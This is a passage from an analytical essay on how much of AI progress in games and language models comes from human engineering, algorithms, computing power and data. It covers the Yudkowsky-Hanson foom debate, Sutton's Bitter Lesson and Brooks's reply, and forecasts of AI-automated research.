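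*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also tries to divide up a real improvement. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, a small model called nanochat matched its performance for $73, about 600 times less. The author suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software better suited to the hardware, and 8 from better data. These multiply to 600, but many other sets of numbers would too, and the author offers them only as a plausibility check. All four factors depended on people's work, and the breakdown doesn't show how much.

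Better records would make the credit easier to divide. Developers could log the number of tuning runs and the hours they spend on each component, including abandoned attempts. They could note which work applies to one game and which they can reuse. For a language-model agent, they could record every change a person makes to the harness between runs. Working copies of old versions would let other researchers combine old and new parts, as Engstrom and colleagues did.

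Stockfish's public tests are a good start because they measure the Elo gain from a single change. The threat inputs gained about 2 to 7 points in the main tests after more than half a year of work. But half a year could mean one volunteer's evenings or several people's full-time jobs, so we don't know how many hours of work each point took. OpenAI later retrained its Dota 2 program from scratch with at most a fifth of the original computing. With a record of the hours spent developing the program, one could work out how much computing each hour of engineering saved.

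## What the division of credit implies for forecasts

A forecaster who knows where a program's gains came from can better guess what will happen on the next task. Gains from a general method should mostly carry over, while gains from game-specific work should carry over little, because someone has to do similar work for every new game. Gains from computing power should appear wherever someone pays for the same amount of computing.

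### From shares of credit to an expected gain

Suppose three programs have each improved their score on one game from 20 to 60, and each starts at 20 on a second game. Researchers have divided each 40-point gain into the parts due to game-specific work, a general method and computing power. Assume that none of the gain from game-specific work carries over to the second game, 80% of the gain from the general method does, and all of the gain from computing power does if the developers pay for that power again.

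| Program | Game-specific work | General method | Computing power | Second game, same computing | Second game, no extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | 5 | 29 | 24 |
| B | 5 | 30 | 5 | 49 | 44 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 30 | 54 | 24 |

The three programs look equally good on the first game. On the second, with the same amount of computing, the expected gain is 9 points for A, 29 for B and 34 for C. The split between engineering and learning also affects the pace of progress. To do well at ten more games, A's developers would need ten more rounds of expert work, while C's would mainly need a bigger budget. For these reasons, it mattered that Brundage wanted to adjust AlphaGo's results for hardware, data and effort, and that Grace credited hardware with about half of the progress in chess.

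The forecaster also has to choose the right score to start from. For GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, that score could be 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on whether the next task allows the memory features used to get the higher one.

The weakest part of the calculation is the rate at which gains carry over, because it can't be estimated from results on a single game. One of the harnesses that ARC Prize commissioned helped enormously on one game its designers hadn't seen and not at all on another. Simply adding the gains also ignores interactions between them. If B's method worked only with C's computing power, the forecaster couldn't treat their gains separately.

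A method can also carry over to a new game when the learned skill does not. MuZero's method worked for both Go and Atari, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this point to Sutton, whose learning algorithm Tesauro had used for backgammon. Sutton replied that DeepMind had not set out to build one agent for all the games. But he also said that no technique in modern deep learning reliably makes a network generalise well. He thought that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers tried different representations until they found one that worked.

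Patel offered language models' progress in mathematics as a counterexample. Sutton answered that nobody knows what was already in those models' training data, so their progress is a poor experiment. If Sutton is right about the researchers' role, some of the 80% in the example also depends on labour.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

The best-known debate about what a game program implies for AI forecasts took place in 2017 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. They had argued since 2008 about whether a single AI system could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind within weeks or hours, a scenario Yudkowsky called "foom". Hanson expected AI's abilities to come mostly from accumulated knowledge and from specialised parts built by many companies, while Yudkowsky expected improvements in a system's basic design, or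 architecture, to matter more.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. DeepMind had discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and ended up with a stronger program. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, the need for such knowledge should have prevented rapid gains. The new program was also simpler, with one network instead of two. Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far better than them in only about two years, without any AI improving its own design.

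DeepMind's tests support part of this argument, since simple changes in network design produced large gains. The tests give less support to the claim about human knowledge, because most of the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero came before DeepMind removed that knowledge.

Yudkowsky also thought one laboratory's large lead was evidence against Hanson. He suggested that others couldn't copy AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise or both. But DeepMind's lead in Go didn't last long. By 2019, Facebook had replicated AlphaZero, and KataGo had surpassed Facebook's version with far less computing.

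Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had many of these, including sorting and linear regression, and they gave superhuman results on specific tasks without bringing human-level AI much closer. In his experience, people solve most problems by combining simple tools in complex ways, and managing the complexity is the hard part. He therefore thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the strongest broad systems, such as the human brain or similarly broad future AI systems. He considered one capable system that relied on a single tool weak evidence. Marcus similarly objected that AlphaZero's machinery might be enough only for games like Go.

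Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but pointed out that people still needed centuries to learn it. A defender of Hanson's view could say that the real world contains facts that are hard to learn however fast an AI thinks. Yudkowsky wanted anyone who relied on that assumption to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson's reply is stronger as a point about breadth than as a reason to ignore AlphaGo Zero. Systems using much the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero later mastered chess, shogi and, in MuZero's case, Atari games, whereas a sorting algorithm doesn't learn to do anything else. In the discussion that followed, one reader who leaned towards Hanson's view said they would change their mind if a long series of AI systems became more capable without becoming more complex.

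### Language models as a test

Large language models are much broader than any game program, so they provide the kind of evidence Hanson asked for. Their basic training method is fairly simple. A single large network learns to predict the next piece of text, and the same network can then translate, write programs and play Pokémon. Getting such breadth from a simple method favours Yudkowsky's view, but the training text contains a vast amount of human knowledge, which favours Hanson's.

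*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written after the release of GPT-4, checks the two men's statements from 2008 to 2013 against later events. For each disagreement, it compares how surprised a believer in each view would have been. It concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, but that the dispute over human knowledge is too unclear for either to claim victory.

On that dispute, the review contrasts AlphaGo Zero with GPT-4 and similar models, which learned from a large share of everything people have written. It notes that Google's PaLM 2 paper credits more people with work on data (18) than with work on architecture. The review also claims that neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, could train without starting from human data. This is wrong about OpenAI Five, for which OpenAI used human games only to vary item purchases. But the agent still depended on human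 knowledge of the game through its scripts and designed rewards.

Hanson was right that human knowledge would matter, but less right about how machines would acquire it. He had thought well of Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements. Yudkowsky had dismissed it, and according to the review he was clearly correct. Language models instead absorbed similar knowledge from text that people had written for other reasons. This difference matters for forecasts because hand-coding needs more labour for each new subject, while existing text covers many subjects at once.

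Existing text may not cover everything that developers want a model to do, though. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* puts the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories. Ho (2026) reports in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. To the extent that people build these environments for particular tasks, the work resembles game-specific engineering, and the gains may carry over to other tasks less than a model's reputation for generality suggests.

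Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about computing power. He thought a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. Hanson expected progress to come when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously. According to the review, this is close to what happened after 2012.

The two also disagreed about how many new ideas human-level AI would need. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, and perhaps only one or two important ones, while Hanson expected a great many small ones. Later experiments suggest that each was partly right, because a few ideas mattered most, as Yudkowsky expected, but were worth far less without the computing power that Hanson emphasised. When Gundlach and colleagues considered only small models, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain in training efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold. Much of the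 rest came from the transformer and one other change, both of which are more valuable at larger scales. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same team, says that growth in computing may be driving what looks like progress in algorithms.

Hanson has said that examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his mind, according to a list of his views by the research group AI Impacts. The transformer is a good candidate, although its advantage grew gradually.

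One commenter disagreed with the review's verdict, giving Yudkowsky a clear advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson one on computing power and large capital investment. The commenter would also have given Hanson the point about human knowledge, because the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating people and game-playing AI "has been an exception rather than the rule". This is a strong reason not to base forecasts on AlphaGo Zero alone.

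### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision to argue that, across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation proved the most effective by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve. But over slightly longer than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available.

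Sutton described a recurring pattern in which researchers build their knowledge into a program. This always helps at first and is satisfying, but eventually the gains level off and the built-in knowledge holds back further progress. A rival approach based on search and learning then overtakes it by using more computation. He accepted that the two approaches need not conflict, but thought they usually do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other and built-in knowledge can complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

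The evidence from games fits the early part of this pattern well. For example, Go knowledge made KataGo's training about 2.6 times as fast. There is less evidence that built-in knowledge later does harm. Removing Stockfish's hand-written evaluation made it very slightly weaker, so the old code was nearly useless but not holding the program back. DeepMind never separately tested whether the human knowledge in AlphaGo Master did harm.

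Sutton's lesson implies that general methods will eventually overtake engineered ones, but forecasters can't use it to estimate when. In NetHack, for example, AutoAscend still scores far above the networks that learned from billions of its moves, and the lesson gives no timescale for a general method to overtake it.

About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton had overlooked the human work that had moved into designing networks and setting up their training. People had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in an image, because a network would need many times more computation to learn this for itself. People also had to choose a network and a training procedure for most new problems.

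Brooks's best example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which one network read as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had not learned to recognise colours reliably in different conditions. Researchers could build that ability in, or they could collect and label enough images for the network to learn it. Brooks argued that labelling the images involves just as much human knowledge, which enters through the labels.

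In "A Better Lesson", a reply to Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", Rodney Brooks concluded that people should count the total cost of a solution, including all the human ingenuity it needs. Sutton's essay says that modern vision networks use convolution and certain kinds of invariance, so he did not deny that some structure remains. The two disagree mainly about whether that structure matters.

How much human engineering matters for a forecast depends on whether people have to repeat it for each new task. Researchers used convolution for Go, Atari and photographs with little change, so it requires little human work per task. A set of labelled road signs helps only with tasks that involve road signs. Brooks is right that both are human contributions, but only work like the labelling should slow progress on each new task.

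Brooks also doubted that computing power would keep growing as Sutton assumed. Some computer architects had said that the doubling time for a single chip had stretched from one year to twenty, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. But according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing used for large training runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, much faster than chips were improving. Much of that growth must have come from bigger budgets, so anyone who uses Sutton's argument to predict the pace of AI also has to predict spending.

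By 2025 many people were citing *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton was less sure that they fit its argument. He told Patel that such models clearly use massive computation but also incorporate a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, since the supply of human text is limited. If that happened, language models would become another example of the bitter lesson, as an approach that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a similar argument from a talk he gave that June.

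As a compromise, Patel suggested starting with a language model that then learns from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice because researchers get locked into it. The record in games is more mixed. AlphaGo fits his description, but DeepMind has published no version of AlphaStar that did as well without human replays.

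Sutton also claimed less for the lesson than many who cite it. He called it an observation about one 70-year period and said it need not apply to the next 70 years.

### EfficientZero: a jump or part of a trend

Forecasters disagree about whether to expect general methods to improve gradually or in sudden jumps. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in writing in November 2021, with EfficientZero as their example. Christiano expects fairly smooth progress in any field where many people are working, and he expects valuable fields to attract many people. Yudkowsky at first thought that EfficientZero might flatly contradict this.

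EfficientZero's scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best on the two-hour Atari benchmark. Yudkowsky argued that the useful measure was how many more frames of play the previous best system would need to catch up, and that the ratio of scores meant little. His measure is like compute-equivalent gain, with practice in place of computing power. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that MuZero's more efficient version would need about four times as many frames to catch up.

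Christiano thought the true factor was probably higher than 4, but took 4 as a plausible figure. He guessed that MuZero was twice as efficient as the best system of the year before, which was about four times as efficient as its predecessor. On those guesses, the three gains together made systems 32 times as efficient over three years. That is a little more than threefold a year, so a factor of 4 is only slightly above the trend.

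He also pointed out that MuZero had not held the record on this benchmark. A small academic group had done better in 2020 with SPR, a system that learned to predict its own internal description of the next screen. EfficientZero combined a similar kind of prediction with MuZero's search, and Christiano thought that combining the two older methods would have been enough to beat the record. Ye and colleagues' ablations fit this account, since removing consistency training, the part that most resembles SPR, hurt performance the most.

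The disagreement then moved to how much effort had gone into the benchmark. If DeepMind had tried hard to improve on it in 2020 and failed, Christiano would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress. He doubted that DeepMind had tried, since learning Atari games in two hours has little economic value. He was willing to bet that transformative AI would come from a field with far more investment than language models had in 2021.

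Yudkowsky accepted that neglect might explain the jump, but replied that the research leading to the most powerful AI could be neglected too. He also objected, fairly, that if a jump on an unprofitable benchmark doesn't count against Christiano's view, smooth progress on other unprofitable benchmarks shouldn't count in its favour. Neither of them had published a forecast for this benchmark beforehand, so the result could not settle which view predicts better. EfficientZero's gains came from general ideas, which suggests that those ideas could help elsewhere, but we can't infer from this when the next such gain will arrive.

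### Where evidence from games misleads

Games offer a clear score and fast practice, which many other tasks lack. A program can play millions of turns of Generals.io in a second. Nobody can run a company or a drug trial at that speed, and people may disagree for years about whether the result was good. A method that works on any game may still work poorly on tasks like these. Sutton made a similar distinction between mathematics, where a program can compute the consequences of its assumptions, and the physical world, where it has to learn them by observation.

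The published record is also a biased sample. Researchers write more papers about programs that work, and people remember the most dramatic results. Suppose each of ten benchmarks has a 10% chance of a sudden jump in a given year. At least one will jump in about 65% of years, and people will discuss the benchmarks that jumped. This is why Christiano thought isolated surprises should count for little unless one also counts the many cases where new work brought only modest progress.

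The review of the 2008 debate covered every checkable prediction in one long document to try to avoid this problem. Similarly, a forecaster could list all the games a method was tried on, including the failures. Few teams publish such a list. The early attempts to extend TD-Gammon's success to chess and Go are well known mainly because later programs succeeded.

### When AI does the engineering

All these forecasts assume that game-specific work needs human labour, but this may be changing. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) says that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) says that the company has built an "automated research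 intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

The companies reported all these figures about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude leads. The share of code Claude writes can also overstate the labour it saves. If Claude writes the routine 80% and people still write the difficult 20%, the engineers may save much less than 80% of their time.

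An outside measurement gives a more modest impression. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a study of contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. The relative increase is large, but it started from a low level, and other changes in the project could explain some of it.

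If AI can do game-specific work, program A in the invented example should score higher on the second game. Its expected score was 29 because nobody had redone the 30 points' worth of engineering. That would rise to 44 if a language model could redo half of the work, and to 59 if it could redo all of it. The gain would depend on the price of running the model, so game-specific work would increase with spending, as computing power does. Huang and Xiao's StarCraft programs are an early example, since language models wrote all the rules.

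Patel suggested to Sutton that hand-crafted solutions might make sense again if the supply of AIs that do research grew as fast as computing power. He argued that human tuning has lost to computation because the supply of human researchers grows slowly. Sutton wasn't persuaded. He replied that AlphaZero had improved by learning from experience without human knowledge, and he saw no reason to bring in expertise from other agents instead.

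Automated research could also speed up progress on the general methods themselves. Forecasters use a number r for the return to research on AI software. Each time the total research done so far doubles, the efficiency of AI software rises by a factor of 2^r. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that more efficient software means proportionally more research. Once the total has quadrupled, the next doubling needs four times as much work as the first. If r is 1.5, research is then eight times as fast, so the doubling takes half as long. If r is 0.5, research is only twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long. In this simple model, progress speeds up without limit if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

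Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Ho, and they depend on how researchers divide the credit for past progress. Suppose researchers estimate r at 1.4 by attributing the whole gain in efficiency to research. If half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from training larger models, the correct value is 0.7, and the forecast changes from an acceleration to a slowdown.

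Ho thinks existing models make this kind of mistake, because they leave out innovations whose value grows with scale. He also thinks many of them assume software progress of about threefold a year, when his own best guess is tenfold, and correcting that would raise r. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, so the correction is very uncertain. On balance, he now considers a runaway acceleration less likely, though still possible. Better data might get around the need for larger training runs, for example if AI systems could build better practice environments for their successors.

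In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of AI researchers, progress could be limited by how well they divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.
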